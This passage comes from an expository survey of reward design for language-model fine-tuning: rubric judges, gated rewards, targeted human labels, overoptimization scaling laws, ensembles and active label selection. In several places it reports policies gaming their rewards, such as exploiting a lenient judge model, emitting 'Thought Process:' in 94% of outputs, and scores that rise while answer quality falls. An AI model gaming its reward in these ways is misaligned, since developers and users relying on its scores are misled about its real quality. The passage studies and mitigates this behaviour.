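Gunjal and others at Scale AI then looked for this kind of exploitation directly in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained a similar 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each subject, they used GPT-4o mini as the judge for one run and a more accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, for another. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics. The researchers counted how often all three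 rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly credited since the last check.

With GPT-4o mini as judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising.

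Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, though GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many. In a third of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In others, the judge inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted text that was on the right topic but missed the specific point. Criteria that each require one explicit thing should therefore be harder to exploit.

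A better judge can't correct for what a rubric leaves out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, a panel of models rated the trained model's answers better than the original model's on 86% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but rated the original model's answers better on 78% when it judged overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight depended on whether an answer contained something, and less than 9% on whether it was true or avoided a fault. The trained model's answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each set-up only once, and the panel's judges were also models, although they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

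They also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrank as the policy learned to meet the criteria unprompted. In the runs with GPT-4o mini, it stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. A developer who can't afford a panel could use this to decide when to stop training.

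Judge models can also fail in cruder ways. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the judge tended to accept any answer that began like a piece of reasoning. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". Adding judges has limited benefit because their errors overlap. In one study, nine leading models together were worth about two independent votes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a method that trains on the scores of several judges and includes the spread between them in the reward.

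### Combining several requirements

Many tasks need more than one kind of check. Suppose a company wants answers to customers' questions to be correct, polite and under 100 words. A program can compare the answer with a key (c = 1 if correct, otherwise 0) and count the words (s = 1 if short enough), while a judge model decides whether the answer is polite (p = 1). The obvious reward is a weighted sum:

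r = 0.5c + 0.3p + 0.2s

The alternative is a gate, which gives no credit at all unless the answer is correct:

r = c · (0.5 + 0.3p + 0.2s)

| Answer | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, polite, 80 words | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, polite, 150 words | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct, curt, 150 words | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, polite, 40 words | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the weighted sum, a wrong answer that is polite and brief earns as much as a correct one that is neither. The model can also give up accuracy for brevity. Suppose that on hard questions it is right 20% of the time when it answers briefly and 35% of the time when it works through the problem in 150 words, and that it is polite either way. The brief answers earn 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and the long ones earn 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.475. Training favours the brief answers unless the extra words raise accuracy by more than 40 percentage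 points.

With the gate, brief answers earn 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2 and long answers earn 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28, so training favours the more accurate style. Training can still trade some accuracy for brevity, because a long answer loses a fifth of its reward. If the word limit is firm, it should be a gate too.

GRPO makes the problem with weighted sums worse. If all eight sampled answers to a question are short and wrong but four are polite, the polite ones earn 0.5 and the others 0.2, for a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so the model is pushed toward polite wrong answers as strongly as it would be pushed toward correct ones if four of the eight were correct and only correctness counted. Reducing the weight on politeness wouldn't change the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. With the gate, all eight rewards are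 zero, so the model isn't pushed toward any of these answers.

That is also the gate's main drawback. A model that rarely answers correctly gets almost no training, even in politeness. OpenAI's rule about full stops was such a gate, and it had the same effect on Gwern's tunes. A gate also makes a checker's mistakes more harmful. Wrongly rejecting a perfect answer halves its reward under the weighted sum, but removes all of it under the gate.

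Commercial documentation often combines scores in a weighted sum. In an example from OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, a model answers questions about a company's security policy with a verdict and an explanation. Half the reward depends on whether the verdict is correct and half on a judge's score for the explanation. One sample explanation includes the claim that the company encrypts data in transit, which the policy doesn't mention. This explanation scores 0.5 under the judge's instructions, so an answer that paired it with a wrong verdict would still receive a reward of 0.25.

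Developers can also use different rewards for different prompts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work that used programs to check closed problems and rubrics to score open questions. That work found that training on both beat training on either alone.

### AI labels with human corrections

Some qualities are hard to put into a rubric but easy to recognise when comparing two answers. A language model can make such comparisons much more cheaply than people can, but it gets some of them wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, proposed spending human effort only on the labels most likely to be wrong. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and the procedure has five steps:

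1. GPT-4o reads a description of the task and the criteria, then picks the better answer in every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those choices.
3. For each pair, a program subtracts the reward of the rejected answer from the reward of the chosen one, and sorts the pairs by the difference. A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned from the rest of the data. A difference near or below zero means that it doesn't.
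4. The program finds the sharp bends in the sorted curve and uses them to divide up the pairs. It keeps the labels at the top. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly prefers the answer that GPT-4o rejected, it reverses the labels without asking anyone. People label the doubtful pairs next to these.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times so that they aren't swamped, and on the AI labels that looked reliable. Steps 3 to 5 then repeat, with a wider range of AI labels as the data becomes cleaner.

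Xu and colleagues used a random quarter of each dataset. In each round, people labelled 4% of that quarter, which is 1% of the full dataset. The final reward model then labelled all the pairs.

They tested this on two public datasets. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, has 161,000 choices between an assistant's replies, based on how helpful and harmless they are. The other, TL;DR, has 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries released by OpenAI. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o's labels were right 74.7% of the time. With human labels for 6% of the dataset, Xu and colleagues obtained a reward model that was right 89.6% of the time on new pairs. On TL;DR, 7% was enough to go from 78.8% to 88.0%. They then trained a language model on each set of labels, and a judge model compared its answers with those of a model trained only by imitation:

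| Source of labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On these figures, RLTHF matched full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the labels, or roughly 9,700 and 6,500 comparisons. Its lead over full human labelling is only about twice the sampling error. The human corrections were essential. When RLTHF started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds without human input raised the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while five rounds with human labels raised it to 87.7%.

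The experiment simulated human labelling using labels from existing datasets, which the researchers had first cleaned. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those it disagreed with, 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They then treated the cleaned labels as the correct answers. Each simulated correction therefore drew on the complete set of human labels that the method is meant to replace, and was probably more consistent than a real person's judgement of a difficult pair. The 6% to 7% is best read as what the method could achieve with very reliable labellers. The experiment also doesn't show how RLTHF's reward model would perform with PPO, because the final training step used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy to fit a fixed set of comparisons without sampling new answers or using a separate reward model.

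Sorting by reward difference would also tend to miss consistent errors. If GPT-4o always preferred longer answers, the reward model would learn that preference, and the affected pairs would appear among the most reliable. The labellers who rewarded copying in 2019 made this kind of error. To guard against it, Xu and colleagues show people a small sample from the top of the curve, less than 0.1% of the data, before the first round. Other methods choose pairs by the reward model's uncertainty, but those address which comparisons to collect.

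### Written critiques

A comparison records which answer is better but not why. In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023), Jin, Mehri and colleagues at Amazon tested whether written explanations could make better use of people's time. For each of the 1,000 records they collected, an annotator read a prompt and an answer, described the answer's strengths and weaknesses, and used that feedback to rewrite the answer. A second annotator reviewed the result.

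They trained Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model, to imitate these critiques and rewrites, and then had it revise ChatGPT's answers to 80 test prompts. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the revised answers 56.6% of the time after one round of revision and 65.9% after five. With only 80 prompts, the 56.6% result could be chance, although human judges preferred the revised answers at a similar rate, 58.2%. Most of the benefit came from the first 600 training records. The trained model did not improve answers on coding or mathematics, which the records did not cover.

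A separate reviser model learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and ChatGPT itself did not change. There was no reward for a policy to exploit, but every improved answer required the extra model to rewrite it.

The critiques seemed to help. When human judges compared a version that wrote a critique before revising with one that revised directly, they preferred the first, though only 54% of the time. Jin and colleagues conclude that models learn more easily from detailed critiques than from comparisons, but they did not test this by training a model on 1,000 comparisons. Writing a critique and a new answer also takes far longer than choosing between two answers, so 1,000 records may take as much work as many thousands of comparisons.

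### Commercial services

Several cloud companies have sold reinforcement learning as a service. The customer uploads prompts and a grader, and the service runs the training. The grader can be a program, instructions for a judge model, or both. OpenAI's guide recommended starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples and avoiding tasks that reward lucky guesses. OpenAI also warned that a model with a 0% success rate on the task can't improve this way.

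OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. The service supported reinforcement learning on only one model, o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

Other companies were still expanding their reinforcement fine-tuning services in 2026. In February, Amazon Web Services (AWS) extended the service on its Bedrock platform to open-weight models (*Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). Customers can write their own scoring code or use a judge model, with templates for tasks such as mathematics and conversational quality. According to AWS, they can also train on stored logs of their own past requests, so they don't have to write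 prompts.

In April, Microsoft (2026) made o4-mini training available in more regions and added three judge models. It recommends starting with 10 to 100 examples and using programs as graders wherever possible, because they are faster, cheaper and more consistent than judge models. It also tells customers to read the model's outputs during training, because scores that rise while the answers get worse are a sign that the policy is exploiting the grader.

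OpenAI and Microsoft differ on whether reinforcement learning suits changes of style, the kind of task Ziegler and colleagues began with. OpenAI lists style among the goals a grader can capture. Microsoft advises against using its service for style or tone, and recommends better prompts or imitation of good examples instead. GPT-2 could not reliably follow an instruction to write cheerfully, but current models can, so for many changes of tone the easiest option may be to ask for them in the prompt.

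## How far can a reward model built on few comparisons be trusted?

A reward model is most accurate on answers like the ones its labellers compared. Training moves the policy toward answers that score highly, which are increasingly unlike any the labellers judged. The answers improve at first, but later the score keeps rising while they stop improving or get worse. Stiennon and colleagues found this when they optimized a summarising policy too strongly against its reward model. Researchers call this overoptimization, and it limits how much a developer can gain from a small set of comparisons.

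### Measuring overoptimization

Measuring the effect directly would require people to judge a huge number of answers at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against the smaller models and tracked how the gold reward changed.

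They optimized with both PPO and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but it shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy followed these formulas:

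Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

PPO: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast true quality improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

The PPO formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the peak comes at about 20 nats, with a gain of 1.8. By 100 nats the gain has fallen to 0.8, and at about 148 nats the policy is no better than when it started. The small reward model's own score tends to keep rising throughout. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Lowering β to 0.3 in this example moves the peak to 106 nats and raises the gain there to 3.1.

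More comparisons also gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to it.

The figure of 2,000 is specific to this set-up, in which the prompts covered a broad range of instructions and each label compared only two answers. Ziegler and colleagues got good results for sentiment from 2,500 choices, but on a single narrow task where each choice was among four continuations.

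Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that it worked like early stopping. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty just made the reward settle sooner. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### Why the gold reward falls

Part of the gap between score and quality is ordinary noise. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, because error accounts for the other point. This noise overstates the quality of high-scoring answers, but picking them still improves quality, so it can't explain why the gold reward eventually falls.

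Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. If the longer answers in the training data were always better, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, and at those lengths the rule no longer holds.

Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers should help with extrapolation. If training covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, their formula predicts an extra gain of βd · log k. In the example above, using two rounds instead of one would raise the gain at the original peak from 1.8 to 3.0. They didn't test this prediction, which assumes that every round's reward model is as good as the first. Keeping the reward models that good requires new labels each round. For Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, online collection had brought no benefit.

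These experiments also leave out failures caused by labellers rewarding the wrong thing, because a gold reward's labels are correct by definition. The labellers of 2019, for example, rewarded copying.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

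They derive this from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible answers, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given answer suitable with probability p. Labellers compare M pairs, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards or of which answers will suit the prompt. The policy then uses the comparisons to pick a suitable answer, while staying within K nats of a starting policy that ignores reward. Its average gain over the starting policy is at most

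σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof limits the gain in two separate ways, one from K and one from M. For K, it uses a standard inequality that holds for any positive number t:

t · gain ≤ K + ln E₀[exp(t(R − μ))]

E₀ is the average under the starting policy. Since that policy ignores reward, the reward R of its answers is normally distributed, and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

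gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For M, the argument is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside this set gains nothing on average. Even if the labels revealed the exact reward of every answer they covered, the policy could do no better than pick the best suitable one. Let Z be that answer's lead over the mean, or zero if no such answer beats the mean. Then exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the suitable labelled answers, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the same expression as before, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K.

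Because the logarithm grows slowly and the square root slows it further, extra labels raise the ceiling very little. The table applies when K is large enough not to matter.

| Comparisons | Ceiling if p = 1 | Ceiling if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.3σ | 3.0σ |
| 50,000 | 4.8σ | 3.7σ |
| 500,000 | 5.3σ | 4.3σ |

A hundredfold increase in labels raises the ceiling by about 22% when p = 1 and by about 41% when p = 0.01.

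Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get reasonably close to the ceiling. With M comparisons, their method ranks about √(2M) answers by comparing every pair, then picks the top-ranked answer that suits the prompt. If p = 1, 5,000 comparisons are enough to rank 100 answers, and the best of 100 normal draws is on average 2.5σ above the mean. With 500,000 comparisons, the method ranks 1,000 answers and the gain rises to 3.2σ, or 29% more. When the labels are noisy, the gain grows in the same way, but the guaranteed gain is smaller.

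These figures illustrate slow growth and don't predict what any real system will gain. The value of p represents how much comparisons made for one prompt help with another. In the most generous case, p = 1, every labelled answer is a candidate for every prompt. The researchers call p a stylized measure and do not estimate it.

The assumption of independent rewards matters even more. Under it, learning that one answer beats another gives no information about a third. A real reward model generalises from features that answers share, such as a cheerful tone, and can score text unlike anything in its training data. When a few comparisons identify such a feature, as they seem to have done for GPT-2's style tasks, the ceiling may not apply.

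### Testing the rule

To test whether real reward models follow the same pattern, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They used the trained models to select answers by best-of-n and recorded the highest average gold reward for any n.

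For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all three reward model sizes, the √(log M) curve explained between 97% and 99%. It fit about as well when the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty replaced best-of-n.

Those results come from noiseless labels. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fit fell to between 95% and 96%. Plain log M then fit about as well as the square root of log M, and even with clean labels the two were only 0.2 to 0.7 points apart. The experiment is strong evidence that gains grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but weak evidence for the square root. Similarly, each doubling of the data added about the same small amount of accuracy to Stiennon and colleagues' reward model.

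The study's design limits the practical conclusions that can be drawn. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger datasets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, and some of the improvement may come from this variety. The researchers also tested only selection among sampled answers, with no RL training and no human labels.

### When to stop

With few labels, optimization should stop early. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the useful KL budget is about ln(2pM), so each tenfold cut in the number of comparisons lowers it by about 2.3 nats. Exceeding the budget brings no further gain in theory, and may make the answers worse if the reward model is imperfect.

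However, the budget is a poor guide to the exact setting for PPO. Gao and colleagues found that PPO moves much further from the reference model than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a sensible limit for one method would be wrong for the other. For 5,000 comparisons and p = 1, the formula gives 9.2 nats. This is close to the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues chose for sentiment, but the match is probably a coincidence.

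Developers have to find the stopping point by checking the policy during training. They can't find it using the reward model being optimized, and a second reward model trained on the same comparisons isn't a reliable check either. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same data and a general language model that had not seen it. The general model detected more overoptimization. It therefore makes sense to save some of the labelling budget for comparing the policy's new answers with the reference model's as training proceeds.

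### Ensembles

Without collecting more labels, a developer can also try to make the reward harder to exploit. The most common approach is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons with different random seeds and combine their scores. If a weakness in one model gives an answer too high a score, the others may still score it correctly.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine scores from five reward models. In this invented example, one of the five models strongly disagrees with the others about answer A.

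| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 1.5 from every model | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A scores higher under the mean, and B scores higher under the two cautious rules. The researchers tested all three rules with a gold reward, reversing 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, they saw overoptimization with the mean but not with either cautious rule. All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 75%.

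Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which constrained the policy enough to substantially lower its final gold reward.

Results on human comparisons were less encouraging. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch, differing only in their random seeds, and fine-tuned each into several reward models. They then used best-of-n to choose summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model as the judge. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's on 85.3% of posts. An ensemble built from one pretrained model reached 87.3%, and a more varied one built from all five reached 90%, but most developers can't afford to pretrain five models.

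Even that ensemble failed where its members made the same mistake. After RL training for helpfulness, roughly 50% of answers were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Training on summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. Every member gave high scores to these features, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

The arithmetic of averaging shows how quickly shared errors use up the benefit. If J reward models have equally large errors and the correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the average error is the following fraction of a single model's:

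1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) build their analysis on this formula. With five models and independent errors, the typical error falls to 45% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 77%, and adding more models can't bring it below 71%. They also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone, because a mistake common to every model looks the same as real quality. Detecting it requires outside evidence, such as new human judgements.

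It is unclear whether the cautious rules are worth using. Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between most of the rules they tried. Taking the mean was usually the best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. In a small test on mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab found no rule that beat the mean.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer a theoretical reason why results might differ. They treat the reward as uncertain and replace it with

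−β · ln(average of exp(−r/β))

When the uncertainty is normally distributed, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. They set β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, for simplicity. The result is close to the mean when β is large and close to the lowest score when β is very small. In the example above, answer A would score about 1.8 at β = 10 and still beat B, but about −0.4 at β = 1. Caution should therefore matter most when the KL penalty is weak, which is where Coste and colleagues saw the largest advantage. Caution helps only if the reward models' disagreement is a good measure of their error.

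### Lowering the reward of unfamiliar answers

Other methods detect unfamiliar answers without relying on disagreement. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers from the policy. The network's error is larger on unusual answers, so they subtracted that error from the reward. Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers but no labels.

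On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, best-of-n with the ordinary reward peaked at 79.3% correct and fell to 71.5% by n = 512. With the correction, it peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. But picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model ended at 80.3%, so the reward model added less than a point. Ignoring the reward model also beat the corrected reward on MATH-500 (11.9% against 10.1%) and on BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks (22.1% against 11.0%). The method protected against a poor reward model largely by giving it less influence. The researchers tested it only for selecting answers, not for RL training.

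Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, changed the reward model itself. Their method repeatedly samples answers, finds those the reward model scores highest, and lowers their scores relative to the scores of the reference model's answers, while keeping the reward model consistent with the human comparisons. High scores should then remain only where the comparisons support them.

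They trained policies with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and a judge model compared the results with human summaries.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The pessimistic reward prevented the collapse, even though the policy ended with a KL divergence of 114 nats from the reference model. A large KL divergence is therefore not harmful in itself if the reward stays accurate. But the ordinary reward with a KL penalty did almost exactly as well with less work. The pessimistic reward had a clearer advantage in a second test, which involved continuing film reviews with positive sentiment and used about a quarter of the usual data. It scored 98.3% on a known measure of sentiment, compared with 91.8% for PPO with an ordinary reward and a KL penalty.

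Few studies compare these methods, and *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that most work on uncertainty in reward models adopts a single method without systematically evaluating the alternatives. For a developer with a few thousand comparisons, a KL penalty and early stopping remain the protections that require the least computation, and a small ensemble is a reasonable addition if there is computing time to spare.

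## Can choosing which answers to compare reduce the number of labels?

When several reward models disagree about an answer, a developer can lower its reward as a precaution. The developer can also ask a person to judge it, since disagreement shows where the reward model can still improve. This is a form of active learning, which means choosing the examples whose labels should be most informative instead of labelling examples at random. In most of the studies described so far, labellers compared answers that the policy had sampled at random, including many pairs whose outcome the reward model could already have predicted.

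Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined active learning with continually updating the policy, and matched the result of 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. However, the labels came from a simulator rather than people.

### Four ways to collect labels

The researchers compared four methods, all starting from the same version of Gemma, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, already trained on demonstrations. For each prompt, the judge chose between two answers, and the methods received the labels in batches of 64.

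| Method | Source of the answers | When the models change | Pair compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all the labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | Most recently trained policy | Every 400 batches (25,600 labels), each time from scratch | Random |
| Online | Current policy | After every batch | Random two of 16 answers |
| Information-directed | Current policy | After every batch | The two of 16 answers whose comparison is most uncertain |

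Online collection should help because the policy's answers improve during training. The judge then compares good answers with better ones, and the reward model has to learn to make these distinctions next. In the GPT-2 experiments, online collection made no difference for style but improved summaries. The prompts here were much more varied, and included writing, coding, mathematics and reading comprehension.

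Periodic retraining provides part of this benefit, but each round retrains both models from the beginning, so frequent rounds take a lot of compute. The online method instead slightly adjusts both models after each batch. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the judge's choices, without a reward model. This worked better than offline training but much worse than the online method.

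### The update rule and the affirmative nudge

For two answers Y and Y′ to a prompt x, the reward model predicts the probability p that the judge would choose Y. Training then changes the policy's weights in the direction

(p − ½ + ε) · ∇ log π(Y|x)

Without ε, this is the policy gradient with p − ½ as the advantage. Training uses each pair in both orders, so if p is 0.8, Y gets a weight of +0.3 and Y′ gets −0.3.

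A second term pulls the policy toward an "anchor", a running average of the policy's recent weights. The usual KL penalty keeps the policy near a fixed reference model, but the anchor moves with the policy, so it slows change without limiting how far the policy can eventually move.

Asghari and colleagues call the small positive constant ε an affirmative nudge. Without it, the online policy improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to a version from before the collapse, or training more slowly, gave a lower win rate than adding the nudge did.

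The nudge slightly strengthens every push toward an answer and weakens every push away from one. If ε is 0.05, for example, weights of +0.3 and −0.3 become +0.35 and −0.25. When the judge rates the two answers almost equally, with p = 0.51, the weights change from +0.01 and −0.01 to +0.06 and +0.04, so training reinforces both answers.

This may help partly because making an answer more probable moves the policy toward text it has just produced, whereas making an answer less probable moves probability to other text, some of which may be nonsense. In theory, adding a constant to every reward has no effect on average if the answers are random samples from the policy, but this method also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, which are not a random sample.

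### Choosing the pair

To find informative pairs, Asghari and colleagues used an epistemic neural network, which can give many different predictions for the same input. The spread of those predictions represents uncertainty in the reward model that more data could remove.

Their version attaches 100 small networks, or heads, to one shared reward model. Each head sums the outputs of two parts, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. Training makes the heads' scores agree on answers similar to the labelled ones, but on unfamiliar answers the random parts still make the scores differ. The heads add less than 5% to the number of parameters, so training them takes far less computation than training 100 separate reward models.

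Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the judge will choose the first answer, and the program selects the pair with the highest variance across the heads. Here are three invented pairs:

| Pair | Predictions of the 100 heads | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | Half 0.2, half 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| C | All 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

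In pair B, every prediction is 0.3 away from the mean, which gives a variance of 0.3², or 0.09, so the program sends B to the judge. Suppose the judge chooses the first answer. Half the heads gave this outcome a probability of 0.8, and the other half gave it 0.2. If both halves were equally credible before, the odds are now 4 to 1 in favour of the heads that predicted 0.8.

Pair C also has a mean of 0.5, but labelling it would be a waste. Every head predicts a 50% chance that the judge will choose either answer, so neither outcome would favour one head over another. The variance across heads distinguishes pairs where a label can reduce the model's uncertainty from pairs where the judge's choice is inherently unpredictable.

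One prompt in the study was to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", and the reward model learns something from a choice between those two.

Like any ensemble, this one can't detect errors that all its members share. The heads could easily share errors because they all use the same internal representation of the text, which stays frozen while they train.

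### Matching 200,000 labels with 20,000

Asghari and colleagues measured the win rate, which is the average probability over 1,000 new prompts that the judge prefers the trained model's answer to the starting model's. With 20,000 labels, the information-directed method reached a win rate that the offline method needed more than 200,000 labels to match. They credit both online updating and the choice of pairs with large gains but give no separate figure for each, so the tenfold saving can be attributed only to the method as a whole, including the nudge.

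The saving in labels doesn't seem to have required more sampled answers overall. The online methods generate 16 answers for each labelled prompt and 16 for an extra unlabelled prompt, or about 32 per label. The offline method needs about four per label, two to compare and two for training the policy. At the point where the methods match, the information-directed method has used about 640,000 answers and the offline method about 800,000.

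But part of the gain may come from how the methods use their sampled answers rather than from better labels. The offline policy trained on random pairs, while the online policies also trained on the best and worst of 16 answers, as ranked by the reward model. This gives a clearer signal for the same number of labels.

A larger question is whether people could replace the simulator. It is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than Gemma, and it learned from real human choices. The researchers chose a large model so that its judgements would be more complex than anything the policy could easily represent. Still, the simulator differs from human labellers in several ways:

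- It follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the trained reward model assumes that same formula. People may not be so regular. The labellers of 2019, for example, came to prefer copied text.
- It supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so a policy that learned to exploit its errors would still appear to have improved.
- It answers at once. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, each of which has to finish before the next begins. If each took half an hour, the typical delay for a label in the GPT-2 project, labelling would continue day and night for six and a half days.
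- Its judgements cost almost nothing. The offline method picked the best of about 20 saved policies by testing each on 1,000 prompts, which adds roughly 20,000 judgements that the label count leaves out. This helped the offline baseline, so it doesn't undermine the comparison, but a developer using human labellers would have to pay for such tests.

Selected pairs may also be harder for people to judge. In another of the study's examples, the two answers in the highest-variance pair were both long and reached the same correct conclusion about a 1933 order on gold, but explained it differently. A tired labeller might choose between them almost at random.

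Outsiders can't easily check the result. The prompts come from an internal Google collection, and Asghari and colleagues write that they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the work. No replication or test with human raters seems to have appeared yet.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that with a million labels, their method would match offline training on a billion. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to each method's win rate w after n labels:

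w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between the methods, and a larger b means faster improvement. To match the win rate that the information-directed method reaches with n labels, the offline method needs a number of labels that grows as n^k, where k is the information-directed method's b divided by the offline method's b.

The two reported matches imply a value for k. Going from 20,000 to a million labels is a 50-fold increase, and the matching offline figure rises 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion. So k is ln 5,000 / ln 50, or about 2.2. The saving is then

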